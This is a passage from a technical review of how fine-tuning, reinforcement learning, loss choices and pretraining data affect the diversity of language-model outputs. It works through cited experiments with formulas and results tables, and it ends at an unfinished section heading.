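Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make this precise with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are identical. It equals Σ p², which is 1 divided by the order-2 effective number. They prove that the collision probabilities of the model and the example distribution differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the examples name ten trees equally often, their collision probability is 0.1. With a divergence of 0.01, the model's collision probability is at most 0.2, so its effective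 number is at least 5. The bound gives no information once the divergence reaches 1, as it easily can for long answers.

Post-training on few examples can leave a model's outputs too narrow or too varied. Random errors in the fitted probabilities make two samples more likely to match on average, because the chance of a match is the sum of the squared probabilities, and squaring gives extra weight to those that are too high. But the model also keeps some of its starting distribution, and if that was broader than the examples, the remaining breadth can outweigh the effect of the random errors.

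Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. For human solutions to programming problems, the score was the structural similarity between two programs. The models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, and training moved them closer to it whether they started above or below. SFT can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. But these datasets contain many people's answers to the same question, while example conversations for a chat model often include only one answer per prompt.

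The distinction between SFT and reinforcement learning also depends on where the SFT examples come from. If a developer samples answers from the base model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest with SFT, the target in the worked example is again 0.91 and 0.09.

### When training drops the KL penalty

Some developers of reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. Without it, a model maximizes its expected reward by giving only the highest-reward answer, even if the others earn only slightly less. If all correct answers earn the same reward, there is no single optimum. When a question has two correct answers, a model that splits its responses 91 to 9 between them scores the same as one that splits them evenly or always gives the same one.

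The result then depends on the path training takes. Consider a model with one adjustable score for each of the two correct answers and one for all the wrong answers together. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, each score changes in proportion to that answer's current probability. The common correct answer starts out ten times as likely as the other, so its score rises ten times as fast at first. By the time 99% of answers are correct, the odds between the two have grown from 10:1 to about 130:1, although their rewards are equal. An update rule that changes log-probabilities in proportion to reward alone would have left the odds at 10:1.

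Chance adds to the problem, because a group of eight samples from the starting model lacks the rare answer 78% of the time, and training then reinforces only the common one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows how a full KL penalty counteracts this drift. The penalty splits into separate parts for the share of wrong answers, the mix among correct answers and the mix among wrong ones. The second part pulls the correct answers back towards their original proportions, which nothing else in the objective does.

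*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. In the worked example, both correct answers would end up with a probability of 0.5.

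A very small penalty doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In theory, as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and argues that a real model, which can't match it exactly, may collapse instead. In his example there are three correct answers, which the filtered model gives 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and keeps these proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. For β below about 0.06, the second scores better on the objective because its gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for losing variety.

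### Predictions that experiments can test

These explanations predict different results for problems with several equally rewarded correct answers. At the ideal optimum with a KL penalty, every correct answer is more likely than in the reference model, so pass@k should not fall below the reference model's at any k. Several studies that Dymetman cites found that pass@k sometimes does fall below that level after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Typicality bias can't explain those cases, because a program that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't favor familiar text. The likelier causes are the training path, a missing KL penalty or the model's inability to represent the optimum.

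For preference training, researchers can compare the log-odds between equally good answers before and after training. If the optimum preserves the reference model's probability ratios, plotting the log-odds after training against those before should give a line with a slope of 1. Typicality bias predicts a steeper slope, and a smaller β should make it steeper still. This test works best with short answers, such as names or numbers, because it is possible to list all the correct ones and compute their probabilities.

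The theory also predicts when pretraining choices should matter most. If two base models differ in how evenly they spread probability over good answers, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should preserve the difference, and typicality bias should enlarge it. Extensive SFT of both models on the same examples should shrink it. Real training runs stop before the optimum, so a result that departs from these predictions could reflect unfinished training rather than a wrong theory.

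## Experiments that change the pretraining loss

Researchers can test how the loss affects diversity by training models on the same data with different losses and comparing their samples. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, cross-entropy would preserve the variety in the data. A different loss can therefore help only if it helps the model learn more from limited data, makes up for an imperfect fit, or is designed to produce a distribution other than that of the data. The experiments so far range from small graph puzzles to training runs on 600 billion tokens.

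### Tasks with countable answers

It is hard to tell whether a story or a joke is new, because nobody can check it against everything the model read in pretraining. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, avoided this problem with four small tasks in which a program can check every output:

- **Sibling discovery** uses a hidden family tree with 5 parents, each with 500 children. Each example names two children and then the parent they share.
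- **Triangle discovery** uses a hidden network of points. An output is valid if the three points it names are all connected to each other.
- **Circle construction** asks for a scrambled list of connections that form a closed loop when put in the right order.
- **Line construction** is the same, but the connections form a chain with two ends.

In the two discovery tasks, the prompt never shows the tree or the network, so the model has to learn the connections from its training examples. The joke that spies wear sneakers has a similar structure to sibling discovery. The punchline comes last, but the writer needs it in mind from the start to choose the words it will connect.

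The score is the share of outputs that are valid, new and different from each other:

Score = number of different valid outputs not in the training data / number of outputs drawn

Suppose a model produces eight outputs for sibling discovery. Three are invalid, two are copies of training examples, and the other three are valid and new, but two of those three are identical. That leaves two distinct outputs that are valid and new, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. In the construction tasks, two lists scrambled in the same way count as the same even if their points have different names.

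### Why next-token training can need more data

The easiest way to produce a valid family is to choose the parent first and then two of that parent's children. A model that does this only needs to learn 2,500 facts about which child belongs to which parent.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training steers the model away from this plan. When the model predicts the parent, its input already contains both children, so it can look up the parent they share. It learns this shortcut quickly, and training then does little to make it plan the parent in advance. It still has to predict the second child from the first, and without a plan it must learn which children go together. There are about 1.25 million such pairs, 500 times the number of facts it would need to learn with a plan.

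A model trained on next-token prediction can still learn the task, but it needs more examples. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the disadvantage to shrink as the training set grows.

They compared next-token training with two alternatives that require the model to predict several tokens at once. Teacherless training hides the earlier tokens of the answer r behind dummy tokens:

Next-token training maximises Σ ln p(rᵢ | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

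Teacherless training maximises Σ ln p(rᵢ | prompt, dummy tokens)

If the children are hidden from the model's input, it can't use them to identify their shared parent. In practice, Nagarajan and colleagues trained on a mixture of the two losses, and the finished model still generated its answers one token at a time.

The other alternative is a diffusion model. During training, it learns to restore text in which noise has replaced some of the tokens. To generate text, it starts with every position masked and fills in the tokens over several steps, in any order. It therefore learns to predict a token from the tokens after it as well as those before it.

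### Results on the constructed tasks

Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 2B on each task. On the two discovery tasks, teacherless training scored nearly five times as high as next-token training, and it also scored higher on the two construction tasks. The comparison used the learning rate that suited next-token training, and tuning the rate for teacherless training increased its lead.

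A diffusion model with 90 million parameters scored up to five times as high as a next-token GPT-2 model with 86 million. At this size, teacherless training helped little or not at all, probably because its loss is hard for small models to learn from.

Next-token models mostly failed by copying their training examples. Teacherless training greatly reduced copying in Gemma, although the model could still memorise. Each training example began with a random string, and when Nagarajan and colleagues gave a teacherless model the same strings, it reproduced the examples perfectly. With new strings, it mostly wrote new answers.

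They also tested their explanation by putting the parent first in the sibling task, so that the natural plan matched the token order. Next-token training improved, as they predicted, but it still scored far below teacherless training on the original order. Teacherless training with the parent first scored highest. The shortcut therefore explains only part of the gap. In the other three tasks, every token depends on the others in the same way, so reordering them would not help.

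These results are weaker evidence about pretraining than the size of the gains suggests. Every Gemma model had already been pretrained with ordinary next-token prediction, so the experiment changed the loss only in fine-tuning. Nagarajan and colleagues also chose the tasks because they require planning, and the researchers accept that next-token training may do better on other tasks. On some tasks, even the best method produced far less variety than the task allows.

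### Random prefixes

The random strings were a separate attempt to increase variety, which Nagarajan and colleagues call seed-conditioning. Each training example starts with a meaningless string of characters, and at test time the model receives new strings. Its output then varies even if it always picks the most probable token, which would otherwise produce the same answer every time. Longer strings gave higher scores. Without any strings, Gemma scored close to zero at every temperature tested because it kept giving the same few answers.

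It isn't clear why this works, since the strings have no connection to the examples that follow them. One hypothesis is that a random string lets the model settle on a single idea at the start. An ordinary model has to compute a token distribution that averages over many possible ideas.

In the small GPT-2 models, the advantage of random strings over temperature sampling on the discovery tasks depended on top-k sampling, which kept only the 50 most likely tokens. The tasks had more than 50 names, so top-k sampling excluded valid answers that a random string could bring back. Diffusion models gained nothing from the strings. The method also requires special training, and nobody knows yet whether it would work on realistic text.

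### Multi-token and diffusion training on ordinary text

The advantage of teacherless training was much smaller on real text. Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles, drew five summaries of each article and measured their overlap with Self-BLEU. When summary quality was equal, larger models with teacherless training wrote slightly more varied summaries than those without it on the XSum dataset. The difference was not always noticeable on CNN/DailyMail, and smaller models showed no gain. Summarisation is a weak test of diversity because good summaries of the same article have to resemble each other.

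Diffusion training doesn't guarantee variety either. Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, built a model that turns a text into lists of numbers, applies diffusion to those numbers and converts them back into words. When they trained all the parts together in the most direct way, the output had low diversity. They fixed this by changing the training procedure, including by gradually increasing the diffusion loss's influence on the lists of numbers at the start. The finished model balanced fluency and entropy better than earlier diffusion models on two text collections. This comparison doesn't show whether diffusion produces more varied text than next-token training on the same data.

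### Cross-entropy as a reward

In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the loss at a much larger scale. They kept next-token prediction but adjusted how strongly each example changes the model. They started by writing cross-entropy as a form of reinforcement learning in which each token is a complete task.

Suppose the model draws a token a with probability p(a) and receives a reward r(a). Reinforcement learning changes the model in the direction that increases the expected reward, known as the policy gradient:

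Σ p(a) · r(a) · ∇ ln p(a), summed over all tokens a

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a change to the model's weights increases a quantity fastest. Cross-entropy training increases ln p(x), where x is the token that actually came next in the text. Its gradient can be written as a sum over the whole vocabulary:

∇ ln p(x) = Σ p(a) · [1(a = x) / p(a)] · ∇ ln p(a)

The term 1(a = x) equals 1 for the actual token and 0 for every other token. The two formulas match if the reward is 1/p(x) for the actual token and 0 for the rest, and is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. Under cross-entropy, wrong tokens lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one.

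The size of the reward affects diversity. If the reward for the actual token were always 1, training would maximise the chance of guessing correctly, and the best model would always give the most common next token. Unlikely tokens would also have little influence on training because the model would rarely draw them. Dividing the reward by p(x) cancels this effect, so the best model reproduces rare continuations in their true proportions.

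### Making the distribution sharper or flatter

Wu and colleagues adjust the reward for the actual token with a setting β:

r = (1/p)^((1 − p)^β)

At β = 0, the reward is 1/p and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. If the actual token has a probability of 0.2, the reward is 5 at β = 0, 5.48 at β = −0.25 and 4.22 at β = 0.5. The negative setting should sharpen the distribution and the positive one should flatten it. The table shows how much each setting changes the strength of an update compared with cross-entropy.

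| Probability of the actual token | β = −0.25 (sharper) | β = 0.5 (flatter) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +1% | −2% |
| 0.2 | +10% | −16% |
| 0.5 | +14% | −18% |
| 0.9 | +9% | −7% |

The sharper setting gives extra weight to tokens that the model already considers fairly likely and almost none to rare ones, so the ideal model no longer matches the data. Suppose one continuation follows a passage half the time and 50 others follow it 1% of the time each. Under cross-entropy, the ideal model gives the common continuation a probability of 0.50 and has an effective number of 14.1. The updates balance at 0.53 and 12.6 with the sharper setting, and at about 0.45 and 16.8 with the flatter one. Sampling from the cross-entropy model at temperatures of 0.97 and 1.05, respectively, would give the same distributions, so both settings are mild in this example.

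Wu and colleagues also test two nonzero rewards for wrong tokens, whose reward is zero under cross-entropy. One setting gives a reward of 0.1 to wrong tokens among the model's 100 most likely, to preserve some probability for plausible alternatives. The other gives −0.1 to wrong tokens outside the top 100, to remove unlikely ones. Because the policy gradient weights each reward by the token's own probability, the first setting adds 0.1 times the total probability of the wrong top-100 tokens to the objective, and the second subtracts 0.1 times the total probability of the wrong tokens outside the top 100.

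The paper describes the penalty on unlikely tokens inconsistently, sometimes as a way of keeping "high local entropy" and sometimes as a strategy for precision. The penalty would normally lower entropy, because it moves probability from thousands of unlikely tokens to the top 100, while the reward for plausible alternatives would raise it. The paper's conclusion that local diversity helps could therefore refer to either setting.

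Two older losses fit the same framework with different rewards. Focal loss multiplies each update by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the actual token, so training concentrates on tokens the model predicts badly. When γ is 2, a token with probability 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual influence. Label smoothing takes a small part of the target probability from the actual token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary, which rewards nonsense tokens as much as plausible ones.

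### A full training run with each loss

Wu and colleagues trained five versions of each model: one with standard cross-entropy, two with different values of β, and two with rewards for wrong tokens. They pretrained each version on 500 billion tokens, then mid-trained it with the same loss on 100 billion tokens that included more reasoning material. Finally, they ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics without a KL penalty.

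Models of three sizes went through all the stages. The smallest had 4 billion parameters. The second had 10 billion but used only about 0.5 billion for each token, and the third had 20 billion but used only about 1 billion.

During pretraining, all versions reached similar perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. As intended, entropy was lower for the sharper setting and higher for the flatter one.

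Wu and colleagues conclude that the sharper setting gives better pass@64 and a better starting point for reinforcement learning. With the flatter setting, entropy fell rapidly early in reinforcement learning, and answers became much shorter before their length recovered. These findings contradict the common view that a model with higher entropy explores more and therefore learns more.

The paper's detailed results support only part of this conclusion. After pretraining alone, all five versions of the largest model had an average pass@64 between 50.0 and 50.6 on four mathematics benchmarks. Larger differences appeared during mid-training:

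| Pass@64 in mathematics after mid-training | 4B | 10B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 55.9 | 55.7 | 63.1 |
| Sharper (β = −0.25) | 55.0 | 55.5 | 66.8 |
| Flatter (β = 0.5) | 54.7 | 54.9 | 64.8 |
| Reward for wrong tokens in the top 100 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 67.1 |
| Penalty for wrong tokens outside it | 56.4 | 55.0 | 65.7 |

The sharper setting clearly beat standard cross-entropy only in the largest model, where all the other alternatives, including the flatter setting, also beat standard cross-entropy. Any of these changes may help at that size, or the single standard run may have turned out badly by chance. Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs that could settle the question. The programming results support the sharper setting slightly more. It beat standard cross-entropy by about 2 points in the two larger models and tied with it in the smallest.

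### After reinforcement learning

The final test used six sets of competition and textbook problems. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers among 128 samples per problem, so it estimates how often a single attempt succeeds.

| After 1,000 steps | 4B accuracy | 4B pass@64 | 10B accuracy | 10B pass@64 | 20B accuracy | 20B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.5 | 51.0 | 14.4 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 65.6 |
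| Sharper | 21.3 | 50.4 | 16.2 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 67.5 |
| Flatter | 21.4 | 50.1 | 14.5 | 49.6 | 32.4 | 68.0 |

In the two larger models, the sharper setting gave higher accuracy than the flatter one, by 1.7 and 3.7 points. It also improved more during reinforcement learning than either of the other settings. The 4-billion-parameter models showed no such difference between the sharper and flatter settings.

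The results for pass@64 are different. This score can change by up to three points between checkpoints 100 steps apart, so an average over the ten reported checkpoints is more reliable than the final value. From the smallest model to the largest, the flatter setting averaged 50.1, 47.5 and 65.9, and the sharper one averaged 49.9, 47.3 and 65.9. Standard cross-entropy was slightly lower at every size, with 49.4, 46.5 and 65.3.

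The sharper setting therefore made single attempts more accurate but didn't increase the share of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts. The flatter model's early loss of entropy apparently didn't reduce its coverage. Reinforcement learning may have mainly lowered the probability of unhelpful tokens that the flatter loss had made too likely.

Some printed results for the largest model contain errors. For the standard and sharper versions, a few AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 rows repeat numbers from the 10-billion-parameter model or seem to belong to the other competition. The printed averages appear to come from the correct values. Without those two competitions, the final pass@64 is 67.9 for the sharper version, 67.7 for the flatter one and 64.8 for standard cross-entropy.

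The penalty on unlikely tokens helped most consistently. After reinforcement learning, it beat standard cross-entropy on both accuracy and pass@64 at all three model sizes, although by only 0.2 points on pass@64 in the smallest model. This fits the theory that models trained with cross-entropy assign too much probability to unacceptable tokens. The reward for plausible alternatives did less well. In the largest model, it had the highest pass@64 before reinforcement learning but the lowest afterwards, although the two measurements used partly different problems.

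Sampling settings make these results harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues tested the base models at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. Since β acts much like a small change in temperature, each version may have a different best temperature, and a comparison at one temperature could favour one of them. A useful further experiment would be to run reinforcement learning on the standard model with a slightly lower sampling temperature. If that model learned as well as the sharper one, developers could get the same benefit without changing pretraining.

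The experiment also doesn't measure output diversity directly, because pass@64 doesn't count different solutions. The results suggest that lower entropy in pretraining needn't reduce coverage in mathematics, but they don't show how it would affect stories or recommendations.

### A bonus for entropy

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, tried a more direct way to increase variety, by adding a reward for entropy to the pretraining loss:

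Loss = cross-entropy − λ · entropy of the model's next-token distribution

The aim was to make the style of model output more like that of human text. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and found that most models use some of them far more often than their training text does and others far less. In three of four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, average overuse was greater after tuning, but none of the four differences was statistically significant. Mahapatra concludes that post-training is not the cause and that the problem should be fixed in pretraining. This conclusion is too strong, because the features vary so much that even a large effect can fail to reach significance. In one pair, average overuse rose almost thirteenfold without a significant difference.

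To test the bonus, Mahapatra trained four 410-million-parameter models from scratch, each for about three passes over the same eight billion tokens of text. Each model then generated 1,000 texts from 15 essay prompts at a temperature of 0.7.

| λ | Perplexity | Distinct-4 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4 | 0.282 | 0.232 |
| 0.1 | 53.6 | 0.406 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 239.3 | 0.696 | 0.220 |
| 5 | 786.5 | 0.803 | 0.267 |

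With the largest bonus, distinct-4 (the share of four-token sequences that are distinct) almost tripled, but perplexity on human text rose to 787, which means that the model typically gives the actual next token about one sixteenth of the probability that the standard model gives it. Mahapatra calls this the best setting and attributes the rise to greater diversity rather than worse quality, although the study includes no human ratings or other checks of whether the output makes sense.

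Adding an entropy bonus to the pretraining loss can move probability to wrong tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and only one can come next, such as the last part of a name. Cross-entropy alone would give that token a probability of 1. With an entropy bonus of weight λ, the loss is lowest when the token's probability is 0.81 for λ = 0.1, 0.11 for λ = 1 and 0.03 for λ = 5. At λ = 5, a model that minimized this loss would therefore put 97% of its probability on wrong tokens, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would raise the correct token's share to only about 39%.

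This kind of error raises distinct-4, because a random token almost always creates a sequence that hasn't occurred before. Self-BLEU, however, was highest with the largest bonus, so those texts overlapped more with each other than the standard model's did.

The model with the largest bonus also matches human style less closely than its score of 0.78 suggests. Mahapatra calculates this score by averaging how often each feature occurs relative to the training text, so a value of 1 would be a perfect match, but overuse of some features offsets underuse of others. The model used "robust" 4.6 times as often as the training text and "landscape" 3.4 times as often, while several other features never appeared.

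The smallest bonus, λ = 0.1, is more promising. It raised distinct-4 by 44% and perplexity by only 11%, and it lowered Self-BLEU slightly. Its average for style, 0.96, was also the closest to human text. Some of the extra variety could be nonsense, since even this bonus takes almost a fifth of the probability away from a token that should be certain. Readers or a program would have to judge the texts to find out how much of the added variety is useful.

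## Experiments that change the pretraining data

In theory, next-token training reproduces the diversity of its data, so the obvious way to change a model's output diversity is to change its pretraining data. Few researchers have tried this, because each version of the data needs its own pretraining run. The two most informative experiments used small models. In one, researchers mixed several answer formats into the pretraining data and tracked which formats remained after reinforcement learning. In the other, they added topic tags to the pretraining text so that later training could leave the model's choice of topic unchanged.

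### A mixture with traceable formats

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on open mathematical data. Almost every mixture contained general mathematical documents and code. To these they added up to three collections of mathematics problems with solutions, all written by other language models:

- **TinyGSM** has 12.3 million problems with solutions in Python. Each solution is a function with the same name.
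- **OpenMathInstruct1** has 1.8 million problems, also with Python solutions, but between special tags.
- **OpenMathInstruct2** has 14 million problems with solutions in ordinary prose.

A program can therefore recognise which collection an answer imitates. Answers in neither code format count as prose.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of format. They mainly used PPO, a standard algorithm, with a KL penalty of 0.001.

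### One format takes over

A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections at first answered in a mix of formats. Within its first pass through the reinforcement learning problems, it began writing almost every answer in the TinyGSM format. Single-attempt accuracy rose fastest during the same period. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers also rose by about 5%, but pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training.

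The other 150-million-parameter models also settled on one format, usually the one that was most accurate after pretraining, which was not always the most common. One model, pretrained on TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but switched almost completely to TinyGSM.

With eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format. It ended up less accurate than the model with four passes, and its accuracy dropped further near the end of training. GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, led to the same format as PPO in each case, so the difference was probably not specific to one PPO run.

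The starting shares therefore don't by themselves predict which format will remain. The extra passes must have changed something else about the model, perhaps how easily it could improve within each format. A developer may therefore be unable to tell from a small sample of the base model's answers how a change in the pretraining data will affect the final model.

The takeover by one format also goes further than it would at the ideal optimum with a KL penalty. At that optimum, wrong answers disappear and the right ones keep their relative proportions. Suppose 28% of a model's answers to a problem use the TinyGSM format and 60% of those are right, while 62% use the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 30% of those are right. About 47% of the right answers then use TinyGSM, so the two formats would have nearly equal shares at the optimum. If one format reaches almost 100% on such a problem, part of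 its lead must come from the path that training took.

Outputs continued to become less varied within the surviving format. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model on TinyGSM alone and tracked small details of its style during reinforcement learning. At first the model used both single and double quotation marks around function descriptions. Later it settled on one kind, although the choice has no effect on the answer.

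### Model size, the KL penalty and the training method

Larger models settled on different formats from smaller ones. After pretraining on all three collections, the 1-billion-parameter model shifted to prose, which was its least common format at the start and less accurate than the TinyGSM format. Its final accuracy was higher than the small model's. After pretraining on TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, the large model ended up with the OpenMathInstruct1 format, whereas the small one had ended up with TinyGSM's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at solving problems in prose, while small ones depend on simple code.

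Raising the KL penalty tenfold, to 0.01, preserved some variety. The small model still answered mostly in the TinyGSM format but kept writing some answers in prose. Its single-attempt accuracy was about the same as with the weaker penalty, and pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave much the same results as setting it to 0.001.

The ideal optimum barely differs between penalties of 0.001 and 0.01, because both are small enough that a reward gap of 1 removes nearly all wrong answers. The stronger penalty probably helped by slowing the drift between equally rewarded answers during training. It didn't help under GRPO, where the model converged on TinyGSM even at 0.01. Zhao and colleagues think this is because their GRPO runs applied the penalty in the loss, while their PPO runs subtracted it from the reward.

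Expert Iteration preserved more of the mix of formats. The model writes 64 answers to each problem, a program keeps the correct ones and removes duplicates, and the base model then trains on the rest with SFT. In later rounds, the newest model writes the answers, but training starts again from the base model. After three rounds, the small models had only a mild preference for one format. This is expected in theory, because the training target is roughly the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. Expert Iteration also learned less than PPO, staying below 45% on GSM8K when it started from a model pretrained on eight passes over TinyGSM, while PPO reached almost 60%.

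### Whether the lost formats mattered

Two formats can express the same solution, so losing a format doesn't necessarily mean losing ideas. The format shares are also counted over all the GSM8K test problems, so they combine variety across problems with variety among answers to one problem. Pass@64 better indicates what a user could still get from the model, and it fell slightly on GSM8K.

A model can lose most of its formats during reinforcement learning and still solve more of the harder problems within 64 attempts (pass@64). Zhao and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter models on 42 years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, before and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K. For the model pretrained on all three collections, pass@64 rose from 25% to 38%. Some of the older AIME problems may overlap with the problems used to create the pretraining data, but pass@64 also rose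 on the problems from 2022 to 2024, from 11% to 16%.

A stable pass@k doesn't rule out a loss of variety either. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, 2026) compared GRPO with RFT. Correct solutions from the GRPO model were 15% less varied in wording than those from the RFT model, but neither method consistently had the higher pass@8 or pass@32 on GSM8K. *Echo Chamber* has no comparable measure of how much correct solutions differ within a format.

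### How much rare material pretraining needs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied the share of one rare kind of problem in the pretraining data. They generated arithmetic problems from graphs that determine which quantity depends on which, then worded them as stories in settings such as a zoo or a school. They trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of these problems, which needed between 2 and 20 operations in a common setting but only two in a rare one.

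Zhang and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on both settings equally, using problems of every length. They counted an answer as correct only if each step was right. When the rare setting had made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models' skills did not transfer to it during reinforcement learning. When it had made up 1%, pass@128 rose greatly, even on problems with 20 operations.

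Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces, and this experiment shows roughly how much pretraining text it can take for a model to produce them. If the share refers to tokens, 1% of the data is 100 million tokens, all on one narrow kind of problem. The threshold might be very different in a large model that learns from related text.

On problems like those in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On somewhat harder problems, it raised pass@128 as well, as long as the problems used for reinforcement learning were just beyond what the model could already do. This may explain why researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

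Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring diversity when they compared correct solutions in the rare setting with reference solutions from the common setting. On harder problems, the models produced more solutions with a new structure, especially when pretraining had included enough of the rare setting. But they didn't compare the models' solutions with each other, so a model that repeated one new structure would also score well.

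*Beyond Scale* (2023) describes models pretrained from scratch on datasets of increasing diversity, with the same number of tokens in each comparison. More diverse data led to better evaluation scores. The study did not measure the diversity of the models' output.

### Pretraining with topic tags

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, changed the pretraining data specifically to protect variety. They treat writing an answer y to a prompt x as two choices, first what it will be about, z, and then how to put it into words:

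p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z), summed over all z

R is the distribution over subjects, and Q is the distribution over texts on a given subject. SFT fits both to the example answers. If a base model spreads its stories evenly over 40 subjects and the example stories cover only 4 of them, a perfect fit reduces the effective number of subjects from 40 to 4. Springer and colleagues want to learn Q from the examples but keep R from pretraining. Their method, annotation-anchored training, has three steps:

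1. **Pretraining.** They split each document at its blank lines and had the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct write a few tags for each piece. For a passage in which a Mrs. Sinclair leaves for the city, the tags included family relationships as the topic and departure as the action. Each piece follows its tags in the training text, so the new model learns to predict tags from the text before them and then to write text that fits the tags.
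2. **SFT.** The same Qwen model tagged each example answer, and the tags went between the prompt and the answer. The loss counted only the tokens of the answer. Training therefore taught the model to write a good answer for given tags, without directly teaching it to prefer the tags of the examples.
3. **Use.** The model reads the prompt, samples some tags and then writes an answer to match. A program removes the tags afterwards.

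As an exception to the masking, the loss in 0.3% of the SFT examples also counted the names of the tag fields, such as "topic", but not their values. This kept the tags in the right format.

Springer and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters on 12, 20 and 50 billion tokens, respectively. Ordinary and tagged pretraining used the same number of tokens, so the tags replaced some normal text. They ran SFT for one pass over about 939,000 examples.

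### Results for stories

To measure diversity, the researchers asked each model for stories that begin with "Once upon a time". Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct gave each story a one-word label for each of eight features, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the imagery. The diversity score is the entropy of each feature's labels, averaged over the eight features.

| Average entropy of story labels | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
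|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Base model, tagged pretraining | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| Ordinary pretraining and SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Tags only in SFT | – | 7.06 | – |
| Anchored model, answering without tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

At 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary SFT lowered the entropy from 8.56 to 6.88. The anchored model's entropy was 8.30, so anchoring closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model. If these entropies are in bits, like the paper's dataset entropies, the effective number of labels for a typical feature was about 377 for the base model, 118 after ordinary SFT and 315 with anchoring.

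These figures compare the anchored model with an ordinary base model, but the anchored model started from a tagged one, which scored only 8.27. Relative to their starting points, the largest anchored model lost nothing and the two smaller ones lost about 0.6 each, so masking the tags doesn't fully protect the tags from change. The same weights produce the tags and the answers, so training on the answers can still change the tags.

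The tagged base models were less varied than the ordinary ones at the two larger sizes, but more varied at 0.6 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues trained only one model of each kind per size, so differences of 0.2 to 0.3 in either direction could partly be chance.

Anchoring had little effect on other abilities. The largest anchored model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the ordinary model averaged 62.4%. On GSM8K, the anchored model scored 36.4% and the ordinary one 35.4%. The anchored models also gave more varied answers on three sets of chat prompts, including *NoveltyBench*, though variety was measured by embedding distance, with its usual weaknesses.

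### Why tags in post-training are not enough

Adding tags to the SFT data would take much less work than tagging a pretraining corpus. Springer and colleagues tested this by starting from an ordinary base model and adding tags only in SFT. At 1 billion parameters, the result was 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method, so tags in SFT alone gave about two fifths of the full method's benefit. They describe the outcome as close to ordinary SFT at every size, but they give a figure only for this one.

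The test also changed the SFT loss, which counted the tags in this version, presumably because the model had never seen any and had to learn to write them. It learned them from the SFT examples, so its tags had the same narrow range. This fits the theory that the variety has to come from a broader body of text, but it doesn't prove that tagging must begin at the start of pretraining. A short mid-training stage on tagged web pages and books might be enough, and it would take far less compute.

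The full method also depends on sampling the tags. When the anchored models answered without writing tags first, their entropy was about the same as after ordinary SFT, and lower at the two smaller sizes. The models could still give varied answers after SFT, but only when they wrote tags first.

### Changing the variety of the SFT data

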